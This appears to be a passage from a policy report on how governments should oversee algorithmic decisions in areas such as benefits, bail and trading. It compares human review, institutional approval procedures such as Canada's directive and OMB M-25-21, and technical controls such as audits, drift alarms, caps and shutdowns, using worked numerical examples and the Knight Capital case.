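Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, offers an explanation for the popularity of requiring human review. The requirement is easy to write into a statute and into software. Compliance is easy to prove because a log records that a person pressed the button or ticked the box, though not whether she thought about the decision. The requirement also changes very little, since courts and agencies already assign decisions to human officials.

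Koulu warned that human oversight in EU policy was "in danger of becoming" a value in itself, an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Her warning, written before the EU AI Act, concerned the direction of policy and was not based on inspecting reviews in practice. Her material includes a European Commission white paper of February 2020, whose options ranged from having a person approve each refusal of a social security claim to building limits into the design, such as a driverless car that hands back control in certain conditions. Koulu objects that the policy documents do not specify how the person and the system must interact for oversight to protect anyone.

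In a companion article, *Human Control over Automation* (2020), she calls the focus on human control "insufficient and misguided". She argues for objecting early because the assumption that human oversight works becomes much harder to challenge once that oversight defines people's legal rights and duties. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, raises the same concern about the adopted AI Act, which expects overseers to detect, interpret and stop failures in systems they may not fully understand.

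Koulu also cites an older study by Kenneth Laudon of the arrival of computers in American public administration. Laudon found that when an outside central authority set a project's aims, they tended to be savings, central control and surveillance of staff, while organisations that set their own aims tended to pursue better internal processes. This supports Green's argument because it locates the important choice at the moment of adoption, when a reviewer at the end of the process has no say. It also complicates his argument, since a decision taken higher up is not automatically a better one.

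### The first stage: a written justification

Green's procedure applies to decisions above some threshold of seriousness and has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report that begins with red lines, meaning uses that no degree of accuracy could excuse. Green would include police facial recognition and predictive policing among these, and several American jurisdictions have banned or suspended one or both.

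If no red line applies, the agency assesses the decision and the algorithm separately. Some decisions follow fixed rules, while others require an official to balance conflicting aims in cases that nobody could classify in advance. The more discretion a decision needs, the weaker the case for an algorithm. The agency assesses the algorithm for trustworthiness, which in Green's sense means that rigorous tests have shown its predictions to be accurate and fair for this task, that the data validly measure the outcome of interest, and that outsiders can see the source code, the training data and how the developers built the system. Whether staff trust the tool is irrelevant to this definition. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

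He combines the two properties in a grid. The cases in italics are illustrations, and the placements are not his.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, alone or mainly. The algorithm has a role only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Michigan's accusations of unemployment fraud* | People decide alone. *Eric Loomis's prison sentence* |
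| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or mainly. *Sorting letters by machine-read address* | People decide, alone or mainly. The algorithm has a role only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County* |

Records can largely settle whether a Michigan claimant received money she was not entitled to, but fraud also requires intent, which takes some judgment to establish. The system's unreviewed accusations were nearly all wrong. Loomis's sentence called for moral judgment, and COMPAS could not count as trustworthy under Green's test, however accurate it was, because its developer kept its workings secret. An address on an envelope has one correct reading, a system that reads addresses is easy to test, and a misrouted letter does little damage. Green thinks too much human involvement in decisions of this type could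 make the results worse.

The placement of Allegheny County's model is the least certain. The model estimates how likely officials are to remove a child from home within two years, and supervisors use the score when deciding which reports to investigate. Removal is itself an official decision and may be a poor measure of neglect. If it is, the case belongs one row up, where Green's default is for people to decide alone.

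Green treats the four cells as the corners of a continuous range, with the required trustworthiness rising as the need for discretion rises. However, a parliament can reduce the need for discretion by passing a rule, for example by fixing the sentence for a crime instead of leaving it to the judge. The decision then moves left on the grid and becomes easier to automate, though it may be no fairer. The grid cannot be used to decide how much discretion an official should have, but it is useful once the law has settled that question.

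### What evidence the agency would need

When people will work with an algorithm, Green would require evidence about how they perform together. Developers would first run laboratory experiments with lay people, which are quick and can expose obvious breakdowns, and then experiments with practitioners. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these trials suggest that it improves human decisions and that people can carry out their planned oversight. After adoption, the agency would have to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, because judges' use of risk scores has shifted over time. For instance, it would track whether overrides differ by race.

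The important comparison is between people working with the algorithm and people working without it. At the invented rates used earlier, the benefits model and its caseworkers together make 1,108 errors a year. The agency has a case for adopting the model if the same caseworkers would make 2,000 errors unaided, but not if they would make only 1,000. Review removes 480 of the model's errors either way, so that figure alone doesn't show that the agency should use the model.

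Such trials are affordable, and planting 200 wrong recommendations among a larger number of right ones is enough to estimate the catch rate to within about seven percentage points. The estimate is probably too high, though, because caseworkers who meet dozens of errors in an afternoon are likely to look harder than they do in ordinary work, where each meets about three a month.

### The second stage: permission

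The agency then publishes its report, and it may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. Green takes his model for cities from local surveillance ordinances. Under the one that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018, a city department that wants a surveillance technology must give the city council a report on its proposed uses, impacts and governance, and make the report public. The council discusses it at an open meeting, then approves or rejects the proposal.

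For state and federal agencies, Green would extend notice-and-comment, the procedure by which American agencies make regulations. An agency announces a proposal, takes public comments and explains how its final rule responds to them, and courts often check whether it responded. This is weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision, and a commenter who opposes the algorithm altogether may get only a reasoned reply. Green offers both as suitable forms of review, but only the council can refuse a department even when it has answered every question well.

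### Building distrust into the institutions

Green says little about how to keep overseers honest and competent. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, addresses this problem using an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust through safeguards that do not depend on it, such as elections, divided powers and citizens' right to sue. Laux applies this idea both to officials who take part in a decision and to auditors who check it later, since either group may lack the skill for the job or have reasons to do it badly.

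He condenses Sztompka's principles into six. *Justification* requires an institution to give reasons for its use of AI and to test whether its overseers can do what it expects of them. *Periodical mandates* rotate auditors so that they don't depend on pleasing one client for their next contract. *Collective decisions* give several people a judgment that one biased or corrupt person might distort. *Limited competence of institutions* prevents any oversight body from gaining a monopoly, because others with comparable technical skill can check it. *Justiciability and accountability* gives people appeals and access to courts, and might make negligent overseers liable. *Transparency* applies to the overseers as well as the model, so the public should learn whether human involvement is real, how well it performs and whether the overseers rely on AI themselves.

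These principles come from democratic theory, and Laux has not tested them in working institutions. He expects them to help with bad incentives but is less sure they will help with skill. Rotation, for example, removes auditors just as they come to understand a system. He also warns that a group can amplify its members' errors, and that much depends on how it votes.

If two caseworkers at the benefits agency check each recommendation independently, and the agency reverses it when either objects, they catch 64% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 40% for one caseworker. But they also reverse about 2% of the right ones instead of 1%, and the total comes to 1,204 errors a year, slightly more than with no review. Three caseworkers who decide by majority catch only 35% of the wrong recommendations but almost never reverse a right one, so the total falls to about 790. That arrangement triples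 the staff cost and requires all three to judge independently, which is hard for colleagues who see the same screen.

### Canada's impact levels

Green surveyed existing policies and found that several required impact assessments, but few contained red lines. None required people and the algorithm to be tested together before use, and none made adoption depend on public approval. Rules in North America include some of these missing elements.

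The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into operation. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. The requirements below come from the text as amended in April 2023.

| Level | Expected effects | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
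|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | May be automated | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | May be automated | None |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | Made by a human | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | Made by a human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

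A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. If it does not, it must publish the experts' review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. The government also keeps the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it, which would have answered Loomis's complaint about trade secrets.

The Canadian scheme closes much of the loophole that Green found in laws against "solely" automated decisions. As the secretariat explains in its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a department cannot avoid the rules by adding a human to the process. Promised safeguards do not lower a project's score either, and according to the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, only a new assessment with updated information can change its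 level. But levels III and IV still rest on the assumption Green criticizes, because they require a human to make the final decision without requiring anyone to show beforehand that the human improves it.

The directive has since changed. The secretariat published draft amendments for comment in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and IAB Canada, a trade body for online advertising, later reported in its *Policy Summer Reading List* that an update had come out. The requirement for peer review from level II upwards also appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's (2025) guidance to departments.

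### Washington and Cambridge

The American federal rule leaves more to the agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21. It classes a use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that have legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless the agency's own chief AI officer grants a waiver.

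The power to stop a use goes further than requiring a reviewer, and it matches Green's view that some systems should not run at all. The memorandum also tells agencies to seek feedback from users and the public. But it gives no outside body a vote, so the official who can waive a requirement works for the agency that wants the system.

Cambridge's ordinance is almost the reverse, giving an elected council the final decision, but only on surveillance technologies. A model that stops people's benefits without monitoring anyone would probably fall outside it. Green describes the procedure but doesn't report how often the council has refused a request. If the council approved every request, departments would still have to put their plans in writing, but the vote would add little further protection.

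### Who picks the examiners

Opponents of institutional regulation often predict capture, in which the body that should control an industry or agency comes to serve it. Canada's rules could allow this. Departments choose their own reviewers, and the secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets them hire a third-party vendor, which has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for more government work. The guide recommends consulting affected groups where possible but does not require it.

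Laux's rotation would help here, and so would a reviewer chosen by the Treasury Board instead of the department. Publication can help outsiders catch a lenient review if they read it. None of these measures protects against pressure on the legislature itself, and when algorithms need political approval, either their critics or their supporters can prevail. Before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked for red lines around uses such as predictive policing and criminal risk assessment. Green recounts that the proposal banned a few practices and classed most of those on the organisations' list as merely "high-risk". American campaigners have won local bans on facial recognition, but only after a hard fight with the agencies that wanted to use it.

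### Can a city council judge a model?

Few councillors can read source code, and few members of the public will study a validation report. Green's division of labour partly answers this objection. Specialists can test the technical evidence in the first stage, and the council then decides whether a stated error rate is acceptable for a stated purpose. Councillors need no training in statistics to ask why the city should track its residents at all.

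The division is less clear than it sounds. Specialists can count deaths and injuries without much argument about what to count, but Laux points out that fairness has no comparable benchmark. Anyone who reports that a model is fair has already chosen a definition of fairness, perhaps in a technical appendix, and the council may approve that choice without noticing it. The agency would have to set out the alternative definitions and say whom each would hurt.

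### The price of waiting

Approval takes time, and meanwhile officials keep deciding as before, sometimes badly. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If the benefits agency's caseworkers make 2,000 errors a year unaided and would make 1,108 with the model, each month of delay leads to about 74 avoidable errors. If they would make 1,000 unaided, each month of delay prevents nine errors. The agency can't know which is true until it has run the trials that Green demands, so the objection applies mainly to delay after the trials have produced evidence.

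Green adds that an agency that refuses an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. He also limits the procedure to high-stakes uses. Canada's levels show how a government might do that, since systems at level I need no peer review or special approval. Updates are harder to handle. A provider may change a model several times a year, and a council that had to vote on every change would either delay fixes or stop reading the reports. The Canadian directive requires a department to revise its assessment when a system's functions or scope change. A new purpose triggers this revision more reliably than a small change in the code does.

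### Assessments written to pass

Koulu's point about the ticked box also applies to institutions. It is easy to require an impact assessment and to prove that one was done, and a department that wants a system has an incentive to answer the questionnaire in the system's favour. *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* goes further, arguing that a fixation on procedure legitimises corporate and state power "under an illusion of control and neutrality". It calls for binding obligations on AI companies instead. If perfect reviewers can make an unjust system look respectable, a public hearing and a favourable vote can surely do so more effectively.

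Green can reply that his procedure, unlike a reviewer requirement, contains a real possibility of refusal, and that his red lines rule out some uses before anyone writes a report. The reply is sound, but it depends on somebody drawing the red lines and on the approving body sometimes voting no. An agency's forecasts also need checking against results. Canada's directive requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are. Yet in the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a government wiki page from the consultation that closed in January 2025, the secretariat still listed its guidance on that duty as "upcoming", more than five years after the directive took effect. Without published results, the public cannot tell whether a department that predicted a 3% error rate achieved it.

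## The case for technical control of the system

An agency that says its error rate is 3% has to measure it, and caseworkers who approve claims one at a time don't produce that measurement. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, bases a legal argument on the difference between a single mistake and a faulty system. In his 2020 article, he rejects a general right to a human decision and tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

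His argument covers decisions about benefits or coercion that the state makes in large numbers and with enough past data to make predictions. He excludes decisions that depend on ethical judgment and those where there is no measurable proxy for what the state wants to know. Critics say that no good measure exists of a defendant's propensity to violence or a teacher's contribution. If they are right, engineering cannot produce a sound model of either.

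### Four arguments for a human decision

Huq disputes the idea that a human should decide because humans would make fewer mistakes. He says that where a person and a machine can do the same predictive task, the evidence often favours the machine. He adds that American constitutional law doesn't guarantee anyone a correct result. The standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions, and courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors to an acceptable level across all cases.

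Claimants might also want to take part and give their own reasons. Huq doubts that an official necessarily shows a claimant more respect than a machine does, since the official may rank her in a few minutes, dislike her, or make her describe her failings to a stranger. He takes more seriously the possibility that she has information the system lacks. His example, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for federal housing assistance. She was cleared only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

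Huq answers that reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. When the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions nearly doubled. Huq also argues that in many benefit decisions the law fixes in advance which facts count, so a claimant's unforeseen circumstances can't change the result. Huq adds that if a model lacks a fact that matters, its designers should add it for everyone instead of leaving reviewers to supply it case by case. The point about fixed facts doesn't help Taylor, because she had no unusual circumstance to plead. The system had a false record, and a rigid rule still gives the wrong answer when applied to false facts.

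Another argument for human review is that the state owes people reasoned decisions about them as individuals. Huq observes that police stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases often come without reasons, and that a model's designers supply reasons earlier, when they choose its data and its purpose. Legislatures already rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seat belts, and he sees no obvious objection to using such evidence for predictions about bail. He concedes that it is a problem when judging past conduct. If the state punishes a woman because people like her usually cheat, she has no reason to be honest, because it would have punished her either way. He thinks this rarely matters because states mostly use machine learning to predict. But accusations of benefit fraud concern past conduct, and Michigan's system made thousands of them, so his concession applies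 to one of the best-known failures in the field.

Finally, human decisions might benefit society as a whole by slowing the use of state power, discouraging blind faith in machines and leaving room for the law to develop. Huq shares some of these aims but thinks an individual right to a human decision serves them badly, because it works only when scattered individuals choose to invoke it. Frequent audits would be a more regular safeguard against blind faith in machines.

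### Who appeals

Huq objects that people without sound complaints will also use a right to human review on request, though the right seems to help only those whom the machine has wronged. He adds that wealth, education or social class may be a better predictor than merit of who appeals. He calls the undeserving appellants "Elizabeth Taylors", in contrast to Catherine. A reviewer has to work to tell the two kinds of appellant apart, and will sometimes believe the wrong one.

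In the hypothetical benefits agency, whether appeals reduce the total number of errors depends on who appeals. Suppose that 400 claimants appeal after the agency stops their payments, and that it stopped 100 of these payments by mistake and 300 correctly. Appeals officers restore 70 of the payments stopped by mistake, but also 90 of those stopped correctly, so the total number of errors rises by 20. At these success rates of 70% and 30%, appeals reduce the total only if more than 30% of the people who appeal had their payments stopped by mistake.

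Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* applies the argument to school grades. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from data about their schools. If such a model favours wealthy schools, appeals will probably widen the gap, because richer families are better able to contest a low grade and nobody contests an inflated one. The essay argues that it is better to complain that the whole tool is defective and have an auditor or ombudsman investigate. Huq's companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, likewise recommends regulation beforehand and collective lawsuits afterwards, because the harm comes from design choices that affect everyone.

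Huq derives this prediction about appellants from economic theory, not from a count of actual appeals. It also treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly cutting off a family is twice as bad as wrongly paying one, the 400 appeals above do more good than harm, even though they increase the number of errors.

### What "well-calibrated" means

Huq uses the term broadly. At a minimum, he means that a tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards, and he also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality. The appeal to industry standards is weak, since he also thinks many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed. Statisticians give the term a narrower meaning that an outsider can test.

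Let *S* be the probability, according to the model, that a claimant is not entitled to her payment, and let *Y* equal 1 if she is in fact not entitled and 0 if she is. The model is calibrated if, for every score *s* that it gives,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*.

Of the claimants with a score of 20%, 20% should turn out not to be entitled. To check this, the analyst sorts claims into bands of similar scores and compares the average score in each band with the share of claimants who were not entitled. If a band with an average score of 20% contains 1,000 claims, she expects about 200 to come from claimants who were not entitled. If she finds 300, the model understates the risk in that band.

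A calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of claimants are not entitled and the model gives everyone a score of 10%, it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one claimant from another. Calibration over all claims can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose the 1,000 claims with scores of 20% come from 900 people in towns, of whom 162 are not entitled, and 100 people in rural areas, of whom 38 are not. The overall rate matches the 20% score, but the true rate is 18% in towns and 38% in rural areas. Claimants therefore need the agency to check both accuracy and calibration for groups like theirs.

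### Tests, limits and logs

Before the agency uses the model, testers run it on old claims that the developers kept out of its training and compare its recommendations with answers that experts have carefully worked out. They can also change one fact at a time, such as by adding a medical certificate to a file. This should sometimes change the recommendation, and if it never does, they have found the fault that the caseworker noticed earlier. The agency can then run the model alongside its staff for a few weeks without letting it affect any payment. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who endorses Huq's conclusion in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), calls for this kind of testing and validation, followed by repeated audits.

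Testing can't cover every future claim or software change, but hard limits can restrict what the system does even when its recommendations are wrong. The agency handles about 160 claims per working day. If the model normally recommends stopping 16 payments a day, the agency might set a daily cap of 30. After a corrupted update, the model might recommend stopping all 160. The software would then stop 30 payments and hold the other 130 recommendations until someone had investigated. The cap doesn't depend on judging which claimants are entitled to payment. This makes it simple and hard to circumvent, but it also means the cap can't protect against a fault that replaces 16 correct stops with 16 wrong ones.

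Logs make it possible to find such a fault and repair the damage. A useful log records the information the model received, the software version, the score, the action that followed and any override. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers had built wrong rules into early American systems for public benefits, mostly by mistake or inattention, and people struggled to challenge the results because the systems often had no audit trail to show the reason for a decision.

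With a good log, the analyst can also help people outside her sample. Once she finds from a few audited claims that the model ignores certain certificates, she can search the log for every claim with such a certificate and reopen them all. She cannot find errors in unaudited claims this way unless they follow a recognisable pattern.

### What a random audit can find

In a random audit, experts re-examine a sample of finished decisions in which every decision had the same chance of selection. If they examine *n* decisions and find a share *p* of errors, the usual 95% interval extends on either side of *p* by

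1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If an audit of 1,000 decisions finds 30 errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The agency can report an error rate of 3%, with a plausible range from 1.9% to 4.1%. If it repeated the audit many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate.

The margin of error from auditing a sample of 1,000 claims is almost the same whether the agency decides 40,000 claims a year or 4 million, so auditing a large system takes little work relative to its size. Auditors can also be more careful, because in the time caseworkers would need to review all 40,000 claims, they could spend forty times as long on each of the 1,000. However, halving the margin of error requires auditing four times as many claims.

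An average error rate of 3% can conceal a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose that 2% of claims, or 800 a year, come from people with certificates from foreign doctors, and that the model gets 15% of these wrong, or 120 a year. An audit of 1,000 decisions will include only about 20 of these claims, with about three errors. In roughly one audit in six, the auditors will find one error or none, and the group will look much like any other. Chance can also make a group look worse than it is. If the agency examines 50 groups of this size and all have a true error rate of 3%, it should expect about one of them to show three errors or more.

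The remedy is to sample small groups more heavily. An audit of 200 of the 800 foreign-certificate claims would estimate their error rate to within five percentage points, and the analyst can adjust the overall average for the extra cases. But she has to suspect in advance that the group matters, and the agency has to record who belongs to it. An agency that doesn't record claimants' ethnicity, for example, can't easily find out whether its model treats ethnic minorities worse.

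### Outcomes that nobody observes

Records of past decisions are a poor substitute for a random sample because an organisation often learns the outcome only in the cases where it acted. Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem. Binns's bank faces this problem because it cannot observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, and so does an agency that checks for fraud only in the cases its model flags.

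Suppose investigators examine the 2,000 claims with the highest scores and find that 1,000 of these claimants are not entitled. Half of the model's warnings were right, but the investigators know nothing about the other 38,000 claims. If 1% of those claimants are not entitled, the model has found 1,000 of the 1,380 claimants who are not entitled. If 5% are not, it has found 1,000 of 2,900. The investigators' records are identical in both situations. When developers retrain the model on these records, it learns only from the kinds of people it already selected.

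The agency can solve much of the problem by investigating some claims at random. Among 500 lower-scored claims, it would expect to find five ineligible people in the better situation and 25 in the worse one. It should also re-examine stopped payments at random, since claimants who give up without complaining do not appear in the appeal figures.

This solution works because an expert can later establish from evidence whether a claimant was entitled to benefits. But a court that jails a defendant before trial can't find out afterwards whether he would have fled. It could release some high-risk defendants at random to get better data, but few people would accept the danger. Researchers can instead compare strict judges with lenient ones, assuming both happen to receive similar defendants. The accuracy of predictions is therefore harder to verify for bail than for benefits, however many decisions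 the court has on file.

### When to sound the alarm

A model that passed every test can later deteriorate, which engineers call drift. This can happen when doctors adopt a new form of certificate, a recession brings different people to the agency, or a supplier updates the software. Some signs appear the same day, such as a jump in missing information or in the number of stops the model recommends. A rise in the error rate takes longer to detect because somebody has to establish the right answers first.

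The analyst therefore has to decide in advance how many errors in her monthly sample of 400 will trigger action. The table shows the chance of reaching that number at different true error rates.

| Alarm threshold, in errors per 400 claims | True rate still 3% (false alarm) | True rate now 4% | True rate now 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 15% | 53% | 97% |
| 20 or more | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| 24 or more | 0.1% | 3% | 53% |

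With a threshold of 16, the agency would face a false alarm about every six or seven months. A threshold of 24 almost eliminates false alarms, but it would miss a doubling of the error rate in nearly half of all months. It would also take about two and a half years on average to detect a rise to 4%, which would add about 1,000 errors in that time. A threshold of 20 is a reasonable compromise if an investigation costs little. The analyst can also add up the excess errors over several months to detect a slow rise sooner.

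The threshold needs a fixed consequence. The agency might decide that 20 errors automatically suspend all further stops until someone finds the cause. If 20 errors only trigger an email, the response depends on whether somebody reads it and is willing to interrupt the work.

### Going back and switching off

A rollback replaces a faulty version of the software with an earlier one, and a shutdown takes the system out of use. Either can fail without preparation. The agency has to keep the old version, check that it still works with current data, and name the people who can order a rollback or shutdown without asking permission.

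The agency also has to decide what happens to claims while the system is off. If payments continue by default, the agency overpays some people during a two-week shutdown and can recover part of the money. If the model instead approved emergency grants, the same shutdown would leave people without money for food. An agency can switch off a system at the first suspicion of a fault only if the default is tolerable, so designers should choose the default before they decide what triggers a shutdown.

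### Automated trading

Stock brokers have had to develop such controls because their computers send orders too quickly for anyone to approve each one. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to the markets. Under the main financial requirement, reproduced in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's controls must reject orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also block orders that appear erroneous, according to the SEC's text adopting the rule.

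The rule requires a barrier between the trading system and the market, an annual review of whether the barrier works, and a certificate from the chief executive. Nobody has to judge whether a given trade is wise. In this report's terms, the rule is institutional regulation that makes technical control compulsory.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, showed what could happen without an effective barrier. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings the firm neither admitted nor denied.

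Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and they didn't test the function again. In July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

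When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 other stocks that it now had to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

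Knight did have people monitoring its trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff also saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts, didn't display account limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the firm added more than $2 million to its positions every second, so an automatic block at the limit would have taken effect almost at once.

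Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made the problem worse because further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so SMARS kept trading while technicians searched for the cause.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have revealed the fault after the installation failed. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule.

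The Knight case is good evidence that human monitoring can't replace automatic limits at this speed. It is weaker evidence that a legal duty produces those limits, since the rule had already applied to the firm for a year when the failure happened. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS failed. A single disaster also can't show how often such limits succeed, because blocked orders are rarely reported.

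### Who picks the number

All of these controls depend on a number that somebody has to choose, and a badly chosen number can defeat the control. A trading limit of $100 billion, for example, would still have been a limit, but nobody would have considered it prudent. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that SEC staff left the level of brokers' thresholds to "reasonable business judgment". According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, examiners at FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, have since found firms with unreasonable capital thresholds. Some firms also let outside trading venues set their limits.

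Brokers and their regulators broadly agree that a firm shouldn't bankrupt itself by accident, but a benefits agency has to choose among measures of error that reflect different ideas of fairness, and it can be mathematically impossible to satisfy them all. In a simplified example, a model gives every claimant a score of either 10% or 90%, and the agency stops the payment at 90%. The two groups in the table each contain 1,000 claimants, and the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

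| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with a score of 90%, whose payments stop | 200 | 500 |
| Entitled claimants among them | 20 | 50 |
| Entitled claimants in the whole group | 740 | 500 |
| Share of stops that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Share of entitled claimants who lose their payment | 2.7% | 10% |

A stop is equally likely to be wrong in both groups, but an entitled member of group B is almost four times as likely to lose her income as an entitled member of group A. When groups differ in the share of their members who are entitled, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both measures. Huq acknowledges the conflict and calls it a problem of equity, not accuracy. He has suggested elsewhere that racial equity means minimising the total harm that errors do to racial minorities. An audit can check whether an agency follows this political principle, but it cannot determine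 whether the agency should follow it.

Defenders of technical control can reply that human review also requires a threshold, because every caseworker has some idea of how sure she must be before she stops a payment. Forty caseworkers may use forty different thresholds, none of them written down, and a claimant can't find out which one her caseworker used. A written threshold applies to everyone, and other people can calculate its effects and object to it before it does any harm.

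The reply shows that a visible choice is better than a hidden one, but it doesn't follow that engineers should make the choice. The experience with brokers suggests that the organisation under control shouldn't make it alone either. A legislature could set the ceiling itself. It might order the agency to stop using the model whenever an audit shows that more than 1% of entitled claimants lose their payments. The analyst would then work out how many claims she must examine to detect a rate above 1%.

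## The case for combining individual review with system-level oversight

A legal ceiling of 1% on wrongly stopped payments would still leave some people without an income. If 36,000 of the benefits agency's 40,000 claims come from entitled people, the agency could cut off 360 of them by mistake every year and stay within the law. It would pass its audits, but each of those 360 people would still need somebody to review their case. In *Binary Governance* (2019), Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, gives a general argument for having both system-level oversight and individual review. Kaminski argues that people object to algorithmic decisions for different reasons and that no single form of regulation addresses all of them.

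### Three kinds of concern

The dominant concerns in this debate, which Kaminski calls instrumental, are about preventing bad results such as errors, bias and discrimination. The usual remedies are audits, oversight boards and technical requirements that developers must meet in advance, all of which act on the system as a whole.

Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. A model might predict benefit fraud fairly well from a claimant's postcode, but a court could still refuse to accept a postcode as a reason for stopping her payment. *Binary Governance* also mentions a driver speeding to hospital. A person who hears this can take it into account even if no rule told her to ask, while a machine may be unable to recognise that it matters.

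Dignitary concerns take several forms. One, which Kaminski considers largely European, is that letting a machine decide about a person treats that person as an object, however good the decision is. Another, which Binns also raises, is that deciding by category fails to treat someone as an individual. A third, more familiar to Americans, is about autonomy. A company that profiles people in secret can steer what they see and therefore what they choose, and they cannot resist an influence they don't know about.

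Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns. A claimant whose payment was stopped can't get a hearing or an explanation from a published error rate. But individual rights do little about error and bias across thousands of cases, because they depend on people noticing that something is wrong and having the energy to complain. Kaminski therefore wants to combine individual due process rights with what she calls collaborative governance, in which public authorities and private companies regulate the systems together, for example through codes of conduct and impact assessments.

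Her claim about justification is open to dispute. Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify their models to a regulator, who is better placed than one claimant to decide whether postcodes should count. If they are right, the concern about justification also calls for systemic regulation. The case for combining the two approaches would still hold, because a regulator is unlikely to discover that a claimant's file contains somebody else's criminal record.

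### How individual cases help the regulator

Kaminski had defended individual rights a year earlier, in a review of an article by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale for the online legal journal Jotwell. Edwards and Veale feared that a right to an explanation would give people a false sense of control over complex systems, and they had more faith in the GDPR's other tools, such as impact assessments, certification and the duty to build data protection into a product. Kaminski welcomed this wider view but thought they had dismissed individual explanations too quickly. Under these tools, companies work out much of the detail themselves, and without some public oversight they may shape the rules to suit their own interests.

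The GDPR doesn't oblige companies to publish their impact assessments, and it mostly excludes campaigners and independent experts from discussions between companies and regulators. The explanations that individuals obtain may therefore be some of the best evidence outsiders have. A newspaper or a charity could collect several hundred of them and show the pattern, though *Binary Governance* concedes that this takes time, money and coordination. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, suggest a less laborious way to link individual review with system-level oversight. They want companies to use the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires to produce "multi-layered explanations" of both the whole system and particular decisions.

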